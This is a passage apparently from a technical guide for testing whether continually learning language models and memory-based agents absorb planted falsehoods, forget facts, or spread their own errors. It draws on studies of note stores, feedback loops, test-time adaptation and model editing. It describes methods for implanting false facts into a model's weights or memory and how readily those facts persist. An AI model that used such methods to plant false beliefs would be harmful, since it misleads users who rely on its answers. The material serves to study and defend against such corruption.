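surviving share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the write) ÷ (log-probability just after the write − log-probability before the write)

If a statement starts at −40, rises to −10 when the model learns it and later falls to −19, the surviving share is 21 ÷ 30, or 70%. In the single-statement condition, the median surviving share was 69% for facts on which the model failed every question. Some of that came from the model's growing familiarity with this type of sentence, since statements it had never trained on also became more probable. Correcting for this reduced the median to 57%.

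The result is good evidence that the writes left a lasting trace, but weaker evidence that the model still has usable knowledge, because the measure covers only the wording of one statement. A model might retain a trace of the wording without being able to use the information in it.

Facts that the starting model already knew have no value from before learning. For these, the tester can compare the probabilities of several answers with those at the start. These invented figures show what to look for:

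| Answer | At the start | After absorption | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (true) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1913 (planted) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 1928 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1940 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Absorption raises the planted year alone. Forgetting spreads probability over many years, and the planted one gains no more than the others.

A tester without access to a model's probabilities can use the method from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked for the rest. They counted a fact as stored if the model got it right in more than half of its gradable attempts, either at this task or at a direct question placed after the same passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they could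 not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Changing the reasoning setting during a run could therefore look like forgetting or recovery, so a tester should keep it the same throughout.

**A tester can measure how quickly the model relearns a lost fact.** The tester retrains a copy of the model on the fact, counts the steps until it answers correctly, and compares that count with the count for a similar fact the model never knew. Faster relearning suggests that some of the original learning survived. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model that had switched languages relearned its first language, German, faster than control models did. It lost that advantage when the researchers removed its earliest layers.

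Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In a test by O'Neill and colleagues, retraining a forgotten fact used all the steps allowed, while learning a new fact took only eight. They suggest that the model had come to answer questions about the old fact with newer content, which training had to displace first. But the varied-example condition had only three facts available for this test, and the single-statement model was too damaged to relearn anything reliably.

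Retraining can also be used on a group of facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers retrained it on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half recovered, which suggests that the model had lost access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. If the knowledge had been gone, accuracy should have stayed near zero.

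Leaving the planted answer out of a test can help separate absorbed errors from forgetting. Psychologists faced a similar problem with eyewitnesses. A witness who saw a hammer and later read about a screwdriver may report a screwdriver, either because the memory of the hammer is damaged or because the later account seems more reliable. McCloskey and Zaragoza had witnesses choose between the hammer and a new tool, and misled witnesses chose the hammer about as often as those who had not been misled. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The fate of memory* that this test might not be sensitive enough to reveal the damage.

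For the bridge, the question would be "Did it open in 1931 or 1928?" If the model in the planted arm chooses 1931 as often as the one in the clean arm, it probably still retains the true year despite the planted falsehood. Comparing the probabilities the models assign to the two years is more sensitive than counting their choices.

Evaluators should run these tests on disposable copies and repeat them late in the run, because a fact that is recoverable in cycle 5 may not be in cycle 60. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves the time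 until a model stops producing the rules but quarters the time until it can no longer interpret them, so a system with a high learning rate may lose knowledge lastingly sooner than its early behaviour suggests. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a bilingual model further trained on one language.

For a system with notes, the tester can read the store. If the true note is gone, the system has lost the fact. If a false note is present, the tester can delete it in a copy and ask again to see whether the answer depended on it.

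### Does forgetting make the next lie easier to learn?

Forgetting a fact should make a model more likely to adopt a planted error about it. In the table of invented probabilities, the true year, 1931, starts out 12 times as probable as the planted one, 1913. If training on the falsehood multiplies the odds of 1913 against 1931 by five, 1931 is still more probable, by 12 to 5. After forgetting, 1931 leads by only 12 to 7, and the same training puts 1913 ahead by 35 to 12.

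This argument wrongly assumes that the same training has the same effect in both cases. Training generally changes a model more when the text is improbable, so a falsehood that contradicts something the model knows well may change it more. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, related statements with very low initial belief ratings tended to rise most, and those with very high ratings tended to fall most. That is partly because a rating near the top of a scale has little room to move except down, and the statements were mostly consequences of the false facts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident knowledge resists change.

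Metales and Grabenheinrich's surprise-driven system absorbed nearly every falsehood about known facts, so the model's prior knowledge gave no visible protection. They added a check that held back claims to which the original model assigned a much lower probability than to its own answer. The check reduced absorption of falsehoods about known facts to 24%, but it did not help with falsehoods about invented people, because the model had no earlier answer for them to contradict.

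If a system uses its current knowledge for such a check, the check stops protecting each fact the system forgets. Metales and Grabenheinrich avoided this by using the original model, which doesn't forget. Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims were generally harder to implant, which suggests that a falsehood might become easier to implant once a model forgets the facts that made it implausible.

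Forgetting the facts that a falsehood contradicts could even make the falsehood less durable. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, facts that contradicted the model's expectations survived later writes better than neutral ones by 12.3 percentage points, though the difference was uncertain. Sun and colleagues also found that claims conflicting with common knowledge lasted unusually long. Without such a conflict, a falsehood might be easier to learn and quicker to fade.

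The evidence is stronger for note stores. In the shared-memory benchmark described earlier, models almost always repeated a lone false note as true, but they gave the false value much less often when the store also held a true note. If a system deletes the true note before the false one arrives, the store contains nothing that contradicts the false one.

None of these experiments tested learning in the weights by first making a model forget a fact and then teaching it a falsehood about that fact. A tester could do this by randomly choosing half of the targeted facts and repeating their true versions in both arms until shortly before the falsehoods arrive. If the planted arm absorbed more falsehoods about the unrehearsed facts than about the rehearsed ones, and the clean arm had also forgotten more of the unrehearsed facts, that would support the idea that forgetting a fact makes a model more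 likely to absorb a falsehood about it. Rehearsal might make the rehearsed facts stronger than they were at the start, so the tester should compare the model's belief margins on them with the frozen copy's before planting anything.

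## Tracing errors the system makes and then learns from

Planted falsehoods show how readily a system absorbs errors from outside. To measure the effects of the system's own mistakes, a tester has to trace them after the system saves them. If the system saves a summary that wrongly dates the opening of the Velden Bridge to 1954, for example, the tester measures how many later errors come from that note and how long they last. The tester needs a record of which writes led to which, and a second run without the mistake for comparison.

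### Recording where each write came from

Each write gets a number and a list of its parents, which are the earlier writes that were in the prompt when the system produced it. Here is part of an invented log:

| Write | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The Velden Bridge opened in 1954 | None (local-history page) |
| 31 | The bridge is newer than the 1940 town hall | 12 |
| 47 | The bridge dates from 1954 | 12, through a user's travel article |
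| 58 | The bridge toll is three euros | 12 (and a council web page) |
| 63 | The bridge is a typical 1950s design | 31 and 47 |

Write 12 has three direct descendants and one indirect descendant, write 63, which counts once although two paths lead to it. Three of the four are false. Write 58 gives the correct toll even though its prompt contained the wrong date, so the tester should count false descendants separately.

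Writes 12 and 47 are linked through an article a user published. The log can show that link only if the article includes the number of the note it was based on. In a closed-loop test, the simulated user can pass that number on, but on the open web it would usually be lost. Systems that learn by updating their weights have a similar problem, because a prompt doesn't show which earlier training example influenced an answer.

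*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses parent lists to study agents that carry out tasks such as online shopping or household chores in a text simulation. After each task, the agent stores a transcript of its actions. It also derives general rules from its transcripts and stores them for later tasks. A transcript's parents are the stored rules that were in the prompt during the task, and a new rule inherits the parents of every transcript it was derived from. These parent lists remain in the log even after the system deletes the rules.

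They need to remain because deleting a faulty rule doesn't undo its effects. Wang and colleagues describe a process they call error reproduction. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the transcript preserves the wrong actions, and the agent later derives the same rule from the transcript. This can happen even after someone has deleted the original. Similarly, deleting write 12 from the bridge log would leave writes 31, 47 and 63 in place.

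In one experiment, the agents either kept the rules they derived or discarded them after a single task. Discarding them raised success on new tasks in all four settings. With the model Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks rose from 26.7% to 54.7%, while with Qwen3-Coder-Next it rose only from 92.7% to 96.0%. The results are consistent with error reproduction but don't establish it, since even a correct old rule can distract an agent from a new task.

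The parent lists provide more direct evidence, but it is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But they don't report group sizes, and task difficulty could explain the pattern. If agents retrieve the same family of rules whenever a task is hard, all those rules will look harmful.

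A parent list therefore shows what a system was exposed to, not what caused an error. To find the cause, the tester has to rerun the system without the suspect statement.

### Changing one statement and running the system again

As with the clean and planted arms, the tester compares matched copies of the system, but splits them just before the mistake. One copy receives the wrong statement and another receives the correct one. A third receives a harmless edit, to measure how much the answers that follow change even when the edit is harmless.

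In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on an assistant that keeps notes about conversations containing text and images. They rewrote a note to give a wrong value or leave out a fact, then let the system keep merging and searching its notes until the conversation ended. In the control run, they only reordered the sentences in the same notes. At the end, they asked a question that depended on the altered fact.

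| Change to the note | Cases | Error still in notes at the end | Affected note retrieved | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after reordering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 80% | 100% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 65% | 85% | 28% | 3% |

A wrong value did much more damage when the system had no other source for the fact. It raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another note or a stored image did.

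When a wrong value led to a wrong answer, the answer quoted the affected note 97% of the time, so a citation to the system's own notes is poor evidence that an answer is right. When asked to check its work without being told that the answer was wrong, the system found no problem in two-thirds of the wrong-value cases. When it learned that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the note seemed to support its answer. The tester should rely on the log, rather than the system's explanation, to find where an error began.

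Jiang and colleagues also restored the correct fact and repeated the questions the system had answered wrongly. Of 267 wrong answers, 209 became correct and three stayed wrong. The other 55 were chance changes or had also appeared in the comparison run. Without these checks, a tester would also have blamed the altered notes for those 55, about a fifth of the failures, which the evidence doesn't support.

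The experiment followed one error at a time to the end of a conversation, so it measures how well errors persist but not how many new errors they produce. The researchers also wrote the starting errors themselves. Once an error is in a note, its origin probably makes little difference to how the system uses it, but natural mistakes may be less clear-cut.

### Four histories from one answer

A system's wrong answer can return to it in two ways. The system may save the answer as a note, or the user may believe it and ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true, such as "Which other bridges opened in 1954?" Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the two separately in *When Errors Become Memories*.

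At one point in a conversation, they replaced the model's answer with two versions, one correct and one wrong, that differed in a single claim. They passed one version to the program that updates the notes. Separately, they passed one version to the model that played the user and wrote the next question. The two choices produce four histories with the same past. The last column of this table contains invented figures to show the calculation:

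| History | Answer given to the memory updater | Answer given to the simulated user | Later replies containing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct | 2% |
| Memory only | Wrong | Correct | 40% |
| Question only | Correct | Wrong | 12% |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | 45% |

Subtracting the clean-history result gives an effect of 38 percentage points for the memory route, 10 for the question route and 43 for both together. The combined effect is 5 points smaller than the sum of the separate ones because a leading question adds less when the system already has the error in its notes.

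Xiao and colleagues wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, on topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. They introduced the error at turn 3 and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. The system rewrote its whole memory after every turn.

They measured four outcomes:

- **In memory:** whether the notes still contain the error.
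- **In natural answers:** whether an ordinary reply states the error or depends on it.
- **Under direct questioning:** whether the error appears when the tester asks about that fact, using the same question in all four histories.
- **In probabilities:** the belief margin with its sign reversed, so that a higher value favours the wrong answer.

The error's influence generally declined over time on all four, but at different speeds. One turn after the error, it appeared in natural answers 58 percentage points more often than with the clean history for Qwen2.5, and 64 points more often for OLMo 3. By the twelfth turn, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. Direct questions revealed the error more often at first, with differences of 94 and 77 points from the clean history, and continued to reveal it for longer. Someone who read only the conversations would have thought the error disappeared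 sooner than it did.

Errors carried through memory had the longer-lasting effect. Wrong follow-up questions mattered less, and mainly when later turns returned to the subject. As in the invented figures, the combined effect of the two was usually no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Xiao and colleagues excluded conversations in which the wrong answer wasn't saved to the notes, leaving 125 conversations for one model and 120 for the other. Their results therefore don't measure how often a system saves its mistakes.

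The decline also depended on how the memory worked. When the researchers switched to a store that kept each turn as a separate entry, the error remained in memory at a high rate throughout. Rewriting the memory seems to have gradually removed the error without correcting it.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent run that shows the difference between correcting an error and omitting it. The agent's notes included the claim that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim survived several rewrites, became vague and finally dropped out, but the notes never recorded that the pot was empty. Another error, about the agent's location, disappeared after a correction and later returned. Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing it, so it can't show how common such errors are. But it gives testers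 a reason to record corrections, omissions and returns separately, and to count the true claims that rewriting removed.

Xiao and colleagues used the clean history for one more experiment, with Qwen2.5 and the rewritten memory only. Before the third turn after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to their state in the clean history. They then asked direct questions and measured the remaining difference from the clean history:

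| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation and next question | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Copying from a clean history shows where the error was. Correcting the notes alone left almost a third of the effect, because the conversation still contained the wrong claim. This method isn't a ready-made repair, since a system in ordinary use has no clean history to copy from.

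### Stores that never delete

Twelve turns are too few to show where a system ends up. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler loop for 150 steps. Their store was append-only, so the system could add records but never remove them. It started with ten records about a number attached to an invented company, and in the main runs nine of them gave a version of the number with one digit wrong. At each step, the model received eight records chosen at random, answered a plain question about the number and saved its answer as a new record.

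The model's part in this loop is its copy function, which is the probability that it gives a false answer for each possible share of false records in the prompt. A model might answer falsely 5% of the time when two of the eight records are false, 40% when four are, and 95% when seven are. Chen and colleagues measured these probabilities by counting the answers during the runs.

The store tends to get worse when the probability that the next record is false exceeds the share of false records already in the store, and better when it is below that share. Suppose six of ten records are false. If the next record has an 80% chance of being false, the expected share rises from 60% to 6.8 out of 11, or 61.8%. If the chance is 40%, the expected share falls to 6.4 out of 11, or 58.2%.

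For a rare error, the threshold is a copying rate of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of records in each prompt. For example, one false record in a store of 100 will appear in 8% of random draws of eight records. To keep the false share at 1%, the model has to repeat the error in one-eighth of those cases, because 8% × 1/8 = 1%. Chen and colleagues give the same threshold for a loop that receives no outside corrections. Comparing the measured copying rate with this threshold predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

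However, a threshold for the average doesn't determine what happens in a single run. At the starting mixture, four of the five models tended to make the store more accurate, but each of them ended with a mostly false store in 68–82% of runs.

The first few records seem to matter most. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run the model still gave the true number, and the store ended 6.9% false. In the other it repeated the false number, and the store ended 99.4% false. The two runs used different invented facts, so the difference may not be due to luck alone. But an early record does affect the false share more, because the store is smaller. Adding one true record to a store of ten reduces the false share by about 9% of its value, compared with about 0.6% for a store of 159.

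The 220 runs, which covered five models, fell into two groups by the share of false records at the end. In 39 runs that share was about 31% or less, and in 173 it was about 51% or more, often close to the maximum of 159 out of 160 records (the original true record never leaves). Only eight runs (3.6%) fell between the groups, compared with 20.6% if the results had been spread evenly. The same gap appeared when 10%, 30% or 50% of the store was false at the start.

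Averages are misleading for a process like this. The pooled mean fairly described only 8.2% of the runs, whereas the median described 68.2%. A tester should publish the result of every run, and needs enough repeated runs to see both outcomes.

The number of false records and their share can also move in opposite directions. In the successful Gemma run, the number rose from nine to eleven while the share fell from 90% to 6.9%. Counting descendants alone would suggest that the error was still growing, but users would have encountered it less and less often.

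### When a score falls but the facts remain

To examine what a falling accuracy score means for such a store, Chen and colleagues also built stores with known shares of false records. They asked each question eight times, drawing new records each time. With a store that was 90% false, Gemma answered 18.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 62.5% correctly at least once in eight tries. Across the four models in this test, the gap between these two rates averaged 38.3 percentage points for stores that were at least half false.

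The true records were still in the store, and the models could still find and use them, but not consistently, because the answer now depended on which records the search step happened to draw. This doesn't help someone who asks once and gets the wrong number, but it changes the tester's diagnosis, because a better search step might restore the score without the system relearning anything. This reasoning applies only to stores that never delete records, since in other stores the true record may be gone.

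The other results also depend on the retrieval rule. Ranking records by similarity to the question, instead of choosing them at random, cut the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points when the store started 10% false, but raised it by about 7 points when the store started 90% false. A copy function measured with one search method therefore may not predict the outcomes with another.

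Most of the experiments also used invented facts. The models were less easily misled in the test with 36 real facts from Wikidata. When every retrieved record was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best, so the invented facts probably exaggerate the risk for common knowledge. Greater ability did not remove the risk, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store.

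### Why some errors grow and some updates help

Researchers saw similar loops before language models kept notes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studied medical prediction models that developers retrain on new patient records. If a model wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the doctor accepts the rating, the record can end up without the diagnosis the patient should have had. The next version then trains on that record as if the model had been right.

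Adam and colleagues warn that a model can eventually learn to predict its own earlier outputs instead of the patients' conditions. The mistakes follow a pattern because they come from the model, and the learning techniques the team tested could not handle such patterned errors. The records also don't show which errors came from people and which from the model, so nobody can later trace an error to its source. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that leaving out outcomes the model could have influenced may help.

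*Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020) introduced SUMER, a method in which a model labels new data with its own predictions, tries to correct the labels and retrains on them. Even without the correction step, self-updating was generally better than not updating the model. On satellite images that might contain ships, self-updating raised accuracy by roughly 10% when people had labelled only 5–10% of the data.

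The two findings are compatible because the ship model's labels filled a gap in its data, while the medical model's errors corrupted outcomes it could otherwise have learned from. The ship model started with very few examples. Some of the labels it added were wrong, but the new images still helped it distinguish ships from land. This benefit shrank as people labelled more of the data.

In a simple test with artificial data, less representative starting examples reduced SUMER's accuracy by about 15%. Its correction step helped little when it made the same mistakes as the model, a problem that Doak and colleagues call model coupling.

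Chen and colleagues found a more extreme version of that problem when they tested a check that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. Once most of the store was false, the check rejected corrections, and every model ended with a store that was about 99% false. Labelling the records with their sources didn't help unless the labels had some connection to whether the records were true. Parent lists are still useful to a tester, but a system won't necessarily become more accurate by reading them.

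New evidence from outside the loop is more promising. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much of it a model needs. In each round, the training data gains *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. Suppose each newly trained model adds at most *δ* to the bias in its training data, such as a tendency to label female doctors as nurses. The total added bias then has a limit, however many rounds there are:

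total added bias ≤ *δ* × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

If *δ* is 2 percentage points and people label half the new examples, the limit is 4 points. It rises to 20 points if they label one in ten, and the formula gives no limit if they label none. The result applies to average bias, not to individual facts, and it assumes that the model doesn't influence the human labels. That assumption fails in the medical example and would fail if travel writers copied the system's dates.

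How the model chooses its answers affects *δ*. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, two-thirds of a set of ambiguous photographs show nurses and one-third show doctors. A model that always chooses the more likely label will call them all nurses, so the next training set will contain too many nurse labels. A model that chooses "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the original balance, although it will often mislabel individual people. In their experiments, retraining could make image classifiers more accurate but also more biased.

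Outside evidence helped more the earlier it arrived. Chen and colleagues made 15 of the 150 new records true, whatever the model answered. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when these records came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. Each schedule had only 15 runs. A larger set of 220 runs per schedule produced the same order, but the rate without true records was 79% instead of 47%, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

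Whether a system's own error spreads or gets corrected therefore depends mainly on how readily the system repeats it and how much independent evidence arrives, especially early on. A tester can estimate the combined effect by counting the new errors that each original error directly produces. Suppose 50 copies of a system each receive one wrong answer, and over the next 20 cycles they write a total of 30 false records based directly on it. Fifty matched copies that received the correct answer write five false records about the same facts. The wrong answers therefore led to 25 extra errors, or 0.5 per original error.

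If every new error produced as many offspring as the first, each original error would lead to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 further error. With 0.9 offspring per error the total would be nine, and with one or more it would have no limit. This calculation is reasonable only while false records are rare, because the models in the append-only experiments copied errors more readily as false records filled more of the prompt.

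In the 60-cycle test, the tester could make these paired copies at cycles 5 and 35, using the closed version of the stream. If the early errors have more offspring than the late ones, the records already stored by cycle 35 are probably diluting new mistakes. If the late errors have more, earlier mistakes may be making new ones easier to repeat. The tester can then check the parent lists to see whether old false records were in the prompt.

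## How long the test must run and how often it must be repeated

An error that produces a few more errors can look harmless after ten cycles and swamp the results by the sixtieth. The arithmetic resembles compound interest. Let *E*(*t*) be the share of tested facts, in percentage points, that the system has come to get wrong by cycle *t*. Then:

*E*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *g*) × *E*(*t*) + *s*

Here *s* is the fresh error that arrives each cycle, for example from false documents or new mistakes in summaries. The growth rate *g* is the rate at which existing errors cause more errors minus the rate at which they disappear. If every 100 errors lead to eight more per cycle and the system corrects three, *g* is +5%.

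### Three systems that look alike at cycle 10

This illustration uses invented numbers. Three systems differ only in their growth rates. Each starts with no errors and picks up 0.1 percentage points of fresh error per cycle.

| Growth rate | Errors at cycle 10 | At cycle 30 | At cycle 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| +5% | 1.26 | 6.6 | 35.4 |

Errors level off at *s*/|*g*| (2 points here) if the growth rate *g* is negative, and accelerate if it is positive.

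A ten-cycle test cannot distinguish these systems. The three totals at cycle 10 are within 0.46 points of each other, but a 90% score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000).

Comparing the clean and planted arms question by question reduces noise. Suppose 13 of 1,000 questions are right only in the clean arm and three are right only in the planted arm. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.4, because the other 984 questions have the same outcome in both arms. Using a separate set of 1,000 questions for each arm would give a standard error of 1.3. With 10,000 paired questions, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points, which is just enough to distinguish the −5% system from the +5% one at cycle 10. By cycle 60, 1,000 questions are more than enough.

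The formula lets errors grow forever, but a system can only get so many facts wrong. If only 40 points' worth of facts can be corrupted, and new errors slow down as fewer of those facts remain intact, the +5% system reaches about 20 points at cycle 60 instead of 35.4.

The growth rate can also change. A model that keeps notes might correct most errors while the note store is small, then copy them once false notes fill the prompt. If *g* is −5% for 30 cycles and +5% for the next 30, the total is 1.6 points at cycle 30. A tester who extended the curve from those first 30 cycles would predict 1.9 points at cycle 60, but the actual total would be 13.4.

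### A collapse that the usual test missed

The clearest real example comes from image classifiers that adjust themselves during use. They receive a stream of unlabelled pictures and update some weights after each batch, usually to become more confident in their guesses. They learn from their own output, like a language model that saves its own summaries.

Researchers often tested these classifiers on 750,000 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur or fog, one after another. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test ten times longer, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two kinds of damage, and one fades over successive images as the other grows. The team first measured a frozen classifier's accuracy on each combination of damage, then ordered the combinations to keep that accuracy nearly constant, so that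 harder images could not be the reason if an updated classifier got worse during a run.

These are the mean accuracies for some of the methods, in per cent:

| Method | Older test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA learns only from confident predictions that differ from its recent ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images.

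ETA more than doubled the frozen model's accuracy on the older test but did far worse than the frozen model on CCC-Medium. Press and colleagues define collapse as doing worse than the frozen model. RDumb had the best average of the methods they tested. EATA avoided collapse with the classifier in the table, but with a different type of network it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model. The older test had ranked EATA above the frozen version of that network.

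The older test's length may not fully explain why it didn't reveal the collapse. If ETA scored about 35% before it collapsed, its mean of 1.1% over the run implies that it stayed at that level for at most about 240,000 images, fewer than the older test contains. The older test switches abruptly between kinds of damage and varies widely in difficulty, which could have interrupted or hidden the decline. A test stream for a language model should therefore be both long and constant in difficulty.

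Resetting works for these classifiers because they relearn quickly. In a separate test, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, and its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. A language model reset to its starting weights would lose every fact it had learned since, and most of those facts would not soon reappear. But a copy that resets every 20 cycles is still a useful comparison, because it shows what recent learning achieves alone. If the continuously updated copy does no better, its older learning adds nothing to its accuracy.

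Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced the fixed schedule with resets triggered when the classifier's predictions concentrate on a few categories more than they recently have. Each reset restores only the layers nearest the output. Applied to ETA, the method averaged 36.7% across the three levels of CCC, compared with 32.9% for periodic resetting and 20.9% for no resetting.

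In the original CCC-Hard, where changes come at regular intervals, periodic resetting raised the accuracy of the ROID method from 9.6% to 14.0% in one set of runs. When the researchers made the intervals random, resetting lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%. A test with changes at regular intervals can therefore overstate how well a system with scheduled maintenance performs.

They also reran ETA without resets on CCC-Medium and got 19.0%, where Press and colleagues had got 1.1%. Both figures are averages over nine runs. The frozen model scored about 17% in both studies, so ETA collapsed in the earlier study but on average stayed slightly above the frozen model in the later one. The published spread was 0.4 points in the earlier study and 6.9 in the later one, so a small spread between runs of one implementation does not guarantee that another team will get the same result.

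### What a stable short run can show

In a shorter test, Guha Majumdar and Saha (*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, August 2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of corrupted images without resetting the models and found no collapse.

Of the three methods, only TENT could really have shown errors building up. BN-adapt recalculates some statistics from each batch and carries nothing learned into the next, so it scored 72.46% on noisy pictures both times they appeared. The paper's version of EATA differed from BN-adapt by an average of 0.09 points in the main experiment, so it was hardly learning. TENT carries its updated weights forward, and its accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when they returned after 160 batches of other damage.

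Press and colleagues had also tested TENT, which averaged 1.4% on CCC-Medium in runs of about 117,000 batches. The two studies used different pictures and networks, so their results don't contradict each other. But 256 batches is close to the 200 or so at which ETA reached its peak, and a test that ends near the peak cannot show the decline. The August study supports only the conclusion that TENT remained stable for 256 batches on one stream, and Guha Majumdar and Saha note that they did not test longer streams.

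Even a long run on one stream may not show whether a model's accuracy will rise or fall on others. Lim and colleagues ran ETA through two image sets 20 times each. From the first pass to the last, its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.8% on one set and fell from 41.2% to 34.2% on the other.

### From sixty edits to two million

Model editing changes a small part of a language model's weights to alter a single fact. Researchers test how well this works over many repeated edits, and these tests are the closest thing to a long-run record for facts stored in weights.

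*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), an early study, reports that nearly all the methods tested on deliberately difficult facts ruined the model in fewer than 60 edits. One method, MEMIT, attempted all 107 edits without ruining the model, but only 23 of them succeeded.

On WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues found that MEMIT and two similar methods collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE declined more gradually, but within 10,000 edits the model performed no better than before editing. They also trained adapters in two ways. Ordinary training did better at first, but blending each period's adapter with the earlier one did better after about 100,000 edits. Someone who stopped testing at 50,000 edits would therefore have chosen ordinary training, which is the worse method for a system that has to absorb 500,000.

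Newer methods last much longer. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) made 10,000 edits while keeping performance on six general language tasks close to the original model's. Its method stops training on a fact as soon as it becomes the most probable answer and limits how much the edited weights can grow. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis et al., 2025) extended its tests to 15,000 edits by storing each one in its own subset of an added layer.

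The largest test is by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, who made up to two million edits. Their method rescales each update using running statistics from all the edits so far. These are its scores with Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| Dataset | Edits | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEditBench | 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
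| WikiBigEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |

The method is clearly more durable than its predecessors, but how stable it looks depends on the dataset. On WikiBigEdit, accuracy on edited facts fell by more than ten points. Scores on unrelated questions rose with more edits, although preserving old knowledge would only keep them from falling. The model may have learned the style of the questions or some of their answers, or the larger sets may have been easier.

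In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined why rescaling helps. In runs of up to 20,000 edits, removing rescaling caused immediate collapse. They also found that the same later edits worked better when made after the earlier edits than when made directly on the original model. Ma and colleagues explain that the running statistics become more accurate as edits accumulate, so a short test of such a method could underestimate its stability.

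### Retention is not truth

All these tests count an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer, whether or not that answer is true. Gupta and colleagues count an edit as successful when the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and they illustrate their method with an edit that makes Singapore the capital of Malaysia. One of their two datasets is CounterFact, whose edits are deliberately false, so a perfect score on it would mean the model had absorbed every falsehood. Gu and colleagues took the facts for their benchmark from Wikidata, so most are presumably true, but the score still measures agreement with the edit.

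An edited model may not have learned a fact in any useful sense either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods with negated questions. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, models also answered "English" when asked what her mother tongue was not. They gave the same answer when the edit itself said her mother tongue was not English. All nine methods failed this kind of check on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. These were not long-run tests, but they show how a model can retain an edited answer without understanding the edit.

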